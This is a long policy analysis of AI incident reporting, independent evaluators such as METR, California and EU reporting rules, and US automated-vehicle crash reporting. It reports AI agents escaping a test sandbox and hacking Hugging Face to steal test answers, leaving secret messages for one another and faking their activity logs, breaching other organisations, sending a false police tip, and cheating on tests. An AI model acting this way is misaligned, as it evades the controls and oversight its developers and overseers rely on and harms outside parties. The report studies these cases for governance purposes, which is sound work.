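Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less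 than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty around it. A fact-checker looking only for false statements might have passed it. Finding the omission took someone who had read both versions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

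The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds that depend partly on how fast AI is speeding up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

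METR's figures are uncertain too. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The team did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR's account is therefore a judgement, though a better-informed one than an outsider could make.

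### What the public could not see

Readers cannot examine most of the reasons for METR's judgement in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment includes a table showing which important evidence the evaluators could discuss and which they could not, and they were also able to disclose whether a finding depended on redacted material. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

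Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risk METR was studying. This is a serious argument, though it would be a poor reason to hide a miscounted survey answer. But the same redaction can protect both the public and the company's lead, and readers can't tell which the company put first.

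Anthropic also invited METR's review voluntarily, and METR published unwelcome findings in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. The August report contained some embarrassing admissions too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses several in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), including a case where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. If a company gets only bad press for being candid, its competitors will learn to admit less.

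But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also set the terms. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and on 15 October it announced new terms. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

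Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

### Who checks the evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR fails any serious test of independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of these employees. It accepts no payment from AI companies but does get free access to their models, which Gyges points out is worth money. Gyges also traces part of METR's recent funding, through the RAND Corporation, to a foundation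 whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

Gyges also objects that METR is small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Gyges's most basic objection is that embedded evaluators lack the authority of the bank supervisors to whom Amodei had compared them, because a bank cannot dismiss a supervisor the government places inside it.

METR's reviews partly answer the charge that it is too friendly, since all three publicly criticized its host. Gyges also wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new publication terms. But those terms do not change who picks the evaluator or who can end the arrangement, and even an evaluator that behaved well may have held back in ways nobody can see because it risked losing access.

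Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a different doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Financial auditors compare a company's books with settled accounting rules, but Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control, so it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that many people can argue over what it means and standards can develop. Nearly the opposite happened in November, when the conclusions were public but most of the evidence was not.

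### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. The law firm WilmerHale explains them on the legal news site Mondaq.

SB 813 directs California's Government Operations Agency to write rules for independent verification organisations, which would assess whether AI systems and models comply with laws and standards. The rules must cover who may qualify, how the organisations must stay independent and how they operate. AB 1405 covers AI auditors more generally. It requires the same agency to set up a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out covered audits in California. From 2029, auditors must also meet transparency and independence requirements and keep their records for at least ten years, so investigators could check what an auditor had seen years before a disaster.

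Both laws regulate the people who do the checking. WilmerHale's summary mentions no requirement in either law that AI developers hire them, so a developer can apparently choose not to. Other laws do require audits in some cases. SB 1119, signed the following day, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, and Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, a year before California's duties for auditors begin.

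When AI companies are audited, they usually choose and pay the auditor. Suppose a developer asks three registered firms for a price and learns that one of them gave a rival a damning report last year. It can hire either of the others, and all three will notice that the critical firm lost the work. An auditor can keep a client without lying, by accepting a narrower scope or describing a serious weakness as an area for improvement.

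METR avoids this pressure by refusing payment, but this leaves it small and dependent on donors. A state could instead assign auditors itself and pay them from a levy on developers, which would leave companies with no say over who inspects them. SB 813 leaves the rules on independence to the agency, and how much of the problem remains will depend on those rules. There are also few qualified people with no link to a developer. Even the Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues lists an adviser who has since joined OpenAI.

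### Employees as a check

Employees may know about a problem before an auditor arrives, and they see drafts that the public never does. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, the kind of document that reporting schemes ask for. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he resigned in October 2026 and warned publicly that the companies building AI were not being nearly careful enough. He concluded that the deeper problem was the companies' culture.

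That same week OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the firings may make other employees hesitant to talk to evaluators.

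SB 53 protects some employees who speak up, but critics consider the protection weak. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. The protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed someone copying a model's weights could be unprotected.

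SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. An employee who took the same concern to an outside evaluator such as METR would probably have no claim under the law. Lawmakers had some reason for this limit, since a right to tell any outsider could become a right to pass on trade secrets. But as outside evaluators do more of the checking, the list leaves out the people best able to understand the complaint.

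### The case against heavier rules

Opponents of stricter reporting rules first object to the fixed costs. A developer needs lawyers, monitoring software and a committee to decide what counts as an incident, and these cost much the same whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, said such costs could become a "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones. OpenAI made a similar point in a 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

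The frontier laws in California and New York address much of this with a $500 million revenue threshold and a computing threshold. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under either law.

The complaint has more force in Europe, where the reporting duty for high-risk systems depends on what a product does. A ten-person firm selling a hiring tool will have to investigate and report serious incidents much as a large one will. The complaint is also more persuasive as a warning that wider requirements might eventually apply to more companies, which was part of Kimura's concern. Legislators can lower a threshold more easily than they can pass a new law.

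The suspicion that large developers back regulation to hold off rivals is harder to test because it concerns motives. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California to widen it in August 2026, a month after its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The change could have been strategic, or OpenAI could have learned something. Kimura said the rules might both favour OpenAI and be necessary.

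Anthropic's record is also mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei says that Anthropic supported SB 53 when doing so was politically perilous, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticized the company over a leaked draft federal bill it had shared with Congress. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin thought it set a very high bar for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

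If large developers mainly wanted to burden start-ups, we would expect them to attack the revenue threshold, but the 2025 letter defended it. Replacing many state laws with one federal law would save money for companies of every size. The evidence better fits a company seeking rules it can accept than one trying to burden its rivals.

The objection about secrecy is stronger. One person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Omitting it weakens the report, but a state office that stored such information, along with detailed accounts of how models had escaped their controls, would be an obvious target for hackers. Filing reports confidentially reduces the risk of publication but does not protect them from theft.

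Reporting can also become paperwork that does little for safety. Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter control of AI, argues that no reasonable set of rules can resist people determined to game it, so rules achieve little in a company without a strong safety culture. Staff who spend their week filling in forms for four authorities have less time to examine the model. METR's reviews lend this concern some support, since Anthropic's long, detailed risk reports still failed to establish their conclusions. But the reports were useful for scrutiny, since METR could challenge the words "not yet by a factor of 2" because Anthropic had put them in writing.

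President Trump's administration has sided with those who want fewer rules and has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves. WilmerHale reports that top AI executives met Trump in Washington in late September 2026 to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. Like the Hiroshima framework, such an approach has the advantage of being quicker to change than a law.

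Self-regulation of this kind can include outside checks. Anthropic says companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But the same government has given voluntary restraint limited support. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Trump opposed it. When Newsom signed the two California laws, he asked Washington for "robust, national regulations" instead.

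## Does reporting capture the events that matter?

Outside checks can improve a report only if a company writes one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and it is still unclear whether any law required OpenAI to report the break-in. The case tests the definitions better than an invented example would, because both companies and outside investigators have published a lot about it and California officials had to say whether their law applied.

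### What happened at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, in an isolated environment and with the usual filters against hacking switched off. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release.

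Hugging Face found and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI says its own security team had also noticed unusual activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious behaviour by the agents earlier, on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

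The models also got into four accounts on other services. Nobody suffered a physical injury, and the known financial damage was small.

### Which rules required a report

| Rule | Would it require a report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: theft or alteration of model weights | No | Somebody must die or suffer bodily injury |
| The same laws: harm from a catastrophic risk | No | The damage was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
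| The same laws: loss of control | No | Somebody must die or suffer bodily injury |
| The same laws: deception of the developer | Disputed | Three conditions must all hold |
| EU AI Act | Arguably not | None of the Act's four harms clearly occurred |
| EU code of practice | Probably, within five days, for companies that signed it | It covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
| OECD definition | No, although the breach counts as an AI incident | The OECD imposes no duty to report |
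| Hiroshima framework | No | It asks about procedures |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | No, although the breach probably counts as a "control incident" | The guidance is voluntary |

The three state laws share a definition, though only California's was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary, rule out three of its four parts because each requires a kind of harm that did not occur. The part on catastrophic risk comes closest to describing what happened. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the ways a catastrophe could come about (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). OpenAI's models did evade its control, but the damage was too small to count.

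The deception clause is harder to apply, because the breach would have to involve deceiving the developer, happen outside a test designed to provoke deception, and carry a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence came in late August, when the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their findings. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports for the San Francisco news site Mission Local that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the people who rely on those logs.

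KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption for tests more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the law's wording, which exempts only tests designed to elicit the deception itself.

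They think the catastrophic-risk condition would be the hardest to meet, because most improvements in AI models raise the potential consequences of what agents do, and this breach fell far short of mass injury or destruction. Someone could reply that an uninstructed attack on a real company is stronger evidence of danger than a higher test score. The clause does not specify how much extra risk is "material".

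Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, was more definite, telling a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the agency told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". On this view, the breach was a hacking case, and the law is meant for rarer and worse events.

Snow spoke about two weeks before the findings on faked logs came out, and was expected to answer yes or no at the hearing. Arnold and Llerena asked whether a careful reader could be sure either way, and found the answer "far from clear". The difference matters little to a company in practice, since the state is unlikely to punish it for not reporting an event that state officials say the law doesn't cover.

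The deception clause is also circular, as Arnold and Llerena point out. A company or official often can't know whether a model deceived anyone, or how much risk has grown, until somebody has investigated. A report is supposed to start that investigation, but the law requires a report only after those facts are known.

Even a clear duty to report would have produced little information. New York's form will require the same four brief items as California's, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. OpenAI's public post of 21 July already contained more than that.

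In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the breach. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) doubt that it had to. The breach killed or injured nobody, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and did not clearly infringe fundamental rights or cause serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. A company that has signed the code of practice would find it harder to argue that it didn't have to report, because the code names serious cybersecurity breaches. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which may show how it interprets the duty to report.

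The OECD would count the breach as an AI incident, since its definition covers systems still in development and damage to a company's finances or reputation. If Hugging Face had blocked the agents before they did any damage, the OECD would have called it a hazard. Nobody would have to fill in the OECD's form in either case. The Hiroshima framework asks companies how they deal with incidents, and OpenAI could answer every question accurately without mentioning the breach.

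The definition that best fits the breach was published after it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three US federal agencies, including NIST, published in October. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator has set. The definition does not require harm, or even any effect outside the company. It excludes cases caused mainly by an outsider's malicious instructions, such as a command hidden on a web page. Unlike the state laws, it therefore distinguishes an agent that someone tricked from one that crossed a boundary unprompted.

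### Disclosure by choice

Other developers found similar failures. The sources for this list are Fischer and Presta, Hoefer, Mission Local and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

| Developer | What its models did | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three outside organisations during tests | Anthropic announced it in July 2026 |
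| Anthropic | Sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October |
| Anthropic | Filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, in May and August | Anthropic told the government, and disclosed it publicly in October |
| Google | Broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |
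| Meta | Gained unauthorised access to outside systems | Meta disclosed it after OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI | Hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it in September |
| OpenAI | Breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system | OpenAI waited a month after discovering it, then emailed a general public inbox |

According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout has clearly met the American states' definition, so these disclosures show what companies do when they can choose whether to report. The companies did disclose, and some went well beyond what a law would have required, giving officials much more information than a state form would have. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let outside investigators in, though on restricted terms. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government.

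The companies also chose when to disclose incidents, and voluntary reporting worked worst on timing. Australia's government could not respond to a breach it did not know about. OpenAI later apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. In two of the listed cases, the public found out only because journalists were already asking. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators.

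The list also doesn't show how often such failures happen. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any, and that Google DeepMind and Meta might have had some they hadn't disclosed. Meta and Google have since confirmed some. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Arnold and Llerena add that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A developer with nothing on the list may be safer than its competitors, or it may have looked less carefully or disclosed less.

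The Philadelphia case had a different cause. Anthropic apparently told the police within a week or two of finding the false tip, but it took about two months to find it. A law that sets a reporting deadline starting at discovery would not have shortened those two months.

### Before release and before harm

State laws give little weight to what happens during testing, when a developer may be running its strongest model with the fewest safeguards. Arnold and Llerena expect this gap to grow as companies use unreleased models for their own research. California's deception clause sensibly exempts tests designed to provoke deception, since companies might otherwise avoid useful experiments because success would mean filing a report. But OpenAI's agents acted outside the experiment, so an exemption could end once a model affects anything outside the test environment.

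California requires summaries of internal-use risks, which can alert officials to a danger but aren't records of events. Arnold and Llerena warn that some states restrict sharing what they learn from such assessments, so a finding that matters for national security could stay with a state office that has little power to use it. They also note that a company has reason to do a risk assessment badly if a duty to report arises only from that assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

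The alert of 27 June was a near miss that reporting rules might not have captured. The breach had not yet happened, and nobody outside OpenAI had reason to know about the alert. The October federal guidance defines a control near miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. That definition would probably have covered the alert, and GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses. But the staff who saw the alert judged that the test could go on, so even under such a rule they might not have recognized it as a near miss and reported it.

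### Harm without a single event

Reporting forms include a field for the date, but some harms have no single date. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable". Suppose that over several weeks some users made bad financial or medical decisions because the chatbot had praised their plans. Each case would be small and hard to prove, and the company would see only conversations that seemed to go well.

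California's law doesn't cover harm spread across many small events, even if the total is enormous, because a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident. The EU's high-risk rules should do somewhat better once they apply. They cover breaches of fundamental rights, so they could apply to a hiring tool that discriminates in thousands of small decisions, though someone would still have to notice the pattern.

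Regular statistics may work better than incident reports for slow harms. A company could, for instance, publish the rate at which users complain of dangerous advice, and officials could watch for a rise. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting because it spares engineers from writing reports during an emergency, but the same schedule would also work for slow harms.

### Harm that the developer cannot see

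Developers use automated filters to check requests and answers as they pass, slower ones to recheck anything suspicious, and others to go through stored logs. Even so, people had to report 38.3% of incidents in the cloud-services study that Sidhu and colleagues cite. These were failures in running a service, so the figure does not measure the share of harms to the public that monitors miss. Unlike a service failure, harm that happens after a user closes the chat may leave no trace on the provider's own machines.

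Sidhu and colleagues conclude that detecting some incidents with widely spread effects depends entirely on the people affected. They may complain to whoever runs the product, go to the police or talk to a journalist. A cloud provider and an app developer may sit between the people affected and the company that trained the model, and none of the three sees the whole event. A reporting duty that falls only on the model's developer therefore misses incidents that the developer never hears about.

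Victims can see the harm but may not know whose AI caused it. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but days passed before OpenAI linked the attack to its own AI. If OpenAI had never done so, no developer would have had a duty to report the attack, even though it was well documented. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever operates it.

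### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer then receives no logs, cannot switch the model off and may never learn how people use it. A requirement to report an incident within 15 days of discovery has little effect if the developer never discovers the incident. The person running the model knows more, but may be the one causing the harm.

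*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that open-weight models raise concerns about "different uncontrolled harms". It lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release as a gap in the rules, separately from mandatory incident reporting. That separation makes sense, because reporting an incident does not let a developer recall a model that people have already copied. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that many of these models come from overseas and that nobody fully understands how they behave.

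For open-weight models, reports would have to come mostly from victims, hosting services and security researchers, whom the American state mandates do not cover. Open models also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used its own open-source models to investigate the July attack.

### Reports that cannot explain the failure

Even when an incident meets every definition, nobody can learn from the report if it leaves out the evidence. Ezell and colleagues' *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* borrows from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups: the system, including its training and the developer's standing instructions; the context, meaning the task, the tools and the information the agent came across; and mistakes in the agent's own processing, such as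 misunderstanding a request.

The Hugging Face breach could have several causes. Training may have rewarded the models for passing tests by any means that worked. OpenAI may have built a weak test environment or given instructions that pushed the models too hard. The models may have misjudged what the task allowed. Each cause would need a different fix, and telling them apart takes the logs, system details and tool information that Ezell and colleagues found missing from public databases. The "short and plain statement" that California requires need not include any of this information. Even full access may not identify the cause quickly. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause it.

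A model's written reasoning can be especially helpful. In one OpenAI evaluation, it showed an agent planning to cheat by skipping tests of its code. Developers consider this reasoning sensitive and submit it to databases only if they choose to. Researchers also found that penalising a model for planning to cheat in its reasoning can teach it to hide the cheating, which makes the reasoning less reliable.

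The faked logs at OpenAI raise a more basic problem. An investigator may receive a complete record that is wrong. Under the October federal guidance, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence and reconstruct what their agents did. GovAI proposes that the law specify what data developers must preserve.

Keeping more logs of ordinary use raises privacy concerns because they contain people's conversations. Sidhu and colleagues warn that these concerns remain even when companies disguise or combine the data. The concerns are weaker for tests like OpenAI's, where the logs mostly record what machines did, so a rule about preserving evidence could reasonably start with those tests.

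### The case for a high threshold

Cal OES reasonably says that not every hack should lead to a report, since AI companies suffer ordinary cyberattacks like any other business.

Models also often misbehave in tests. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model, told to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. If every unauthorised act by a model required a report, officials would receive thousands of reports of acts like this.

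A threshold based on harm is also easier to apply. People can usually agree that somebody has died, while "loss of control" could mean a model that ignored one instruction or a model that nobody can switch off. A company that tests its models more thoroughly will find more to report, so a broad reporting duty could make it look worse than a careless competitor. Reporting candidly also carries legal risk, as Hoefer notes.

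These arguments are good reasons not to require reports of everything, but they don't justify the present threshold. If companies must report only deaths and enormous losses, officials will mostly receive reports of events they already know about. Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the threshold to the burden, so that many kinds of event require a brief notice and only the worst require a long report. Companies could combine and anonymise some of the brief notices, so that those that test thoroughly would not suffer for what they find.

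The number of serious breakouts also looks small enough so far for a state office to read a short notice about each one. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A rule limited to incidents in which a model affects someone outside the company would exclude the fake screenshots but still cover the Hugging Face incident.

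### Moves to lower it

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring companies to disclose hacks by their AI agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for any behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data.

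This would include the Hugging Face breach, in which the models took test answers from a private database. It probably would not include the visa applications or the false police tip, because in those cases the model seems to have used a channel open to anyone. It would also exclude a model that took over part of OpenAI's own network and went no further. OpenAI's wording asks developers to watch for such conduct but does not require them to report it.

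Governor Newsom went further on 18 September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. These include an updated definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* quotes the aim as covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Whether that includes the visa applications will depend on how lawmakers define losing control. They could borrow the federal definition of a control incident.

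The state released the recommendations on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, a day shorter than New York's, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about an event a company chose not to report. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting" into law.

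The recommendations address only catastrophic risk. They leave out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health, although their co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for those harms later. The shorter deadline would do little when a company is slow to notice what its model has done. If the Philadelphia tip had been reportable, a 48-hour limit could have saved at most 13 days compared with the present one, and Anthropic took about two months to find the tip. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring is narrower than the state's plan, but it addresses the delay in noticing.

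## Who uses the reports, and for what?

A shorter deadline helps only if somebody can read the report and act on it when it arrives. In California, developers file through the portal of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES. The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* invites reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of risk from internal use. By law, the center's main mission is to make damaging cyber incidents in the state rarer and less severe. Its staff should know what to do with a report of stolen model weights, but they may have less experience with a model that deceived its developer without breaking into any system.

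Cal OES reviews developers' incident reports, and it or the attorney general may pass them to other state and federal officials. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires them to first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law does not list other developers as recipients, so if a report described how an agent had escaped from its test environment, Cal OES could tell a federal agency but would have no set way to warn another company whose tests have the same weakness.

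The internal-use summaries have even fewer readers. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause on sharing reports with other officials does not mention the summaries.

Cal OES has not published how many reports it has received from developers or the public, or what it did with them. Its first anonymised summary is due to the legislature and the governor on 1 January 2027. The State of California's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed under that section as of August 2026. The list has a column for a link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read the summary. Ten months after the law took effect, Singer and colleagues still listed how to sort incident information among the choices California had to make.

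A 2025 analysis by a California Assembly committee said the scheme was meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". SB 53 provides for the tracking, but it gives Cal OES no power to make a developer fix anything. The governor's November recommendations, drawn up by experts, would let state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters. The state could then act on an urgent report itself.

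### Reports in Europe

In the EU, the AI Office already receives reports about the most capable models. National authorities will receive most reports about high-risk systems, and when an incident breached fundamental rights, they must also tell the national bodies that protect those rights. An equality body could therefore learn about a discriminatory hiring tool even though it would never otherwise have seen the developer's paperwork. But the duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems has not begun in practice, so national authorities have received few or no reports under it.

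The AI Office has not published the reports it receives or a count of them. Outsiders learn of a filing only when the company or a journalist reveals it. The best-known filing is OpenAI's notice about the Hugging Face breach. The Office then opened an investigation, which is the clearest case so far of officials acting on an AI company's own notice.

### Crash reports for automated cars

The most developed example of officials using AI incident reports is in US road safety. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, issued a standing order requiring more than 100 car makers and technology companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system does all the driving, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot,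 steers and brakes while a person watches the road.

A crash can count if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that rule, a company could leave out a crash because the driver had grabbed the wheel a second earlier or the system had switched itself off. A company that failed to report faced a penalty of about $23,000 a day, up to roughly $115 million.

NHTSA amended the order in 2025, effective June. The agency said the changes were meant to focus on the information most important for safety and cut unneeded paperwork.

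| | 2021 order | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a severe crash, such as one that kills somebody or sends them to hospital | One day after the company learns of it | Five days |
| Driver-assistance crash whose only serious result was that a car needed towing | Report | No report |
| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Monthly report | Monthly report, if damage probably exceeds $1,000 |

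The agency also publishes the data as individual entries that name the company. Companies can ask it to black out details as confidential business information, and Tesla has done so for most of its descriptions of what happened. Even so, the public can see much more than California will publish about AI incidents.

NHTSA has used the reports to decide what to investigate. In October 2024 it opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after noticing four reports of crashes in which the cars had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the company's Full Self-Driving system on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A police officer at any one scene could have blamed the weather or the driver, but the agency had all four reports.

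| Investigation | Part played by the crash reports | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Autopilot, from August 2021 | One source among several for the 956 crashes that NHTSA analysed | About 2 million cars, December 2023 |
| Waymo robotaxis hitting gates, chains and similar objects, from May 2024 | Supplied some of the collisions, alongside other accounts | 1,212 robotaxis, May 2025 |
| Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses, from October 2025 | Did not start it; NHTSA acted on a news report | More than 3,000 robotaxis, December 2025 |

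These recalls were software updates, and Waymo had already installed its fix for the gates and chains before the formal recall. The order covers only crashes, so when a robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, its operator did not have to report it. A video of the car prompted the inquiry.

### The penalty on Cruise

Officials can use a report only if it describes what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

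Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA within a day and updated its report ten days later, as the order then required. Both reports left out that the car had dragged the person it hit, although Cruise staff knew about it. An official who read them would have thought that the robotaxi had hit someone it had little chance of avoiding. The dragging was a separate, fixable failure in how the car decided what to do after a collision. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for that fault in November 2023.

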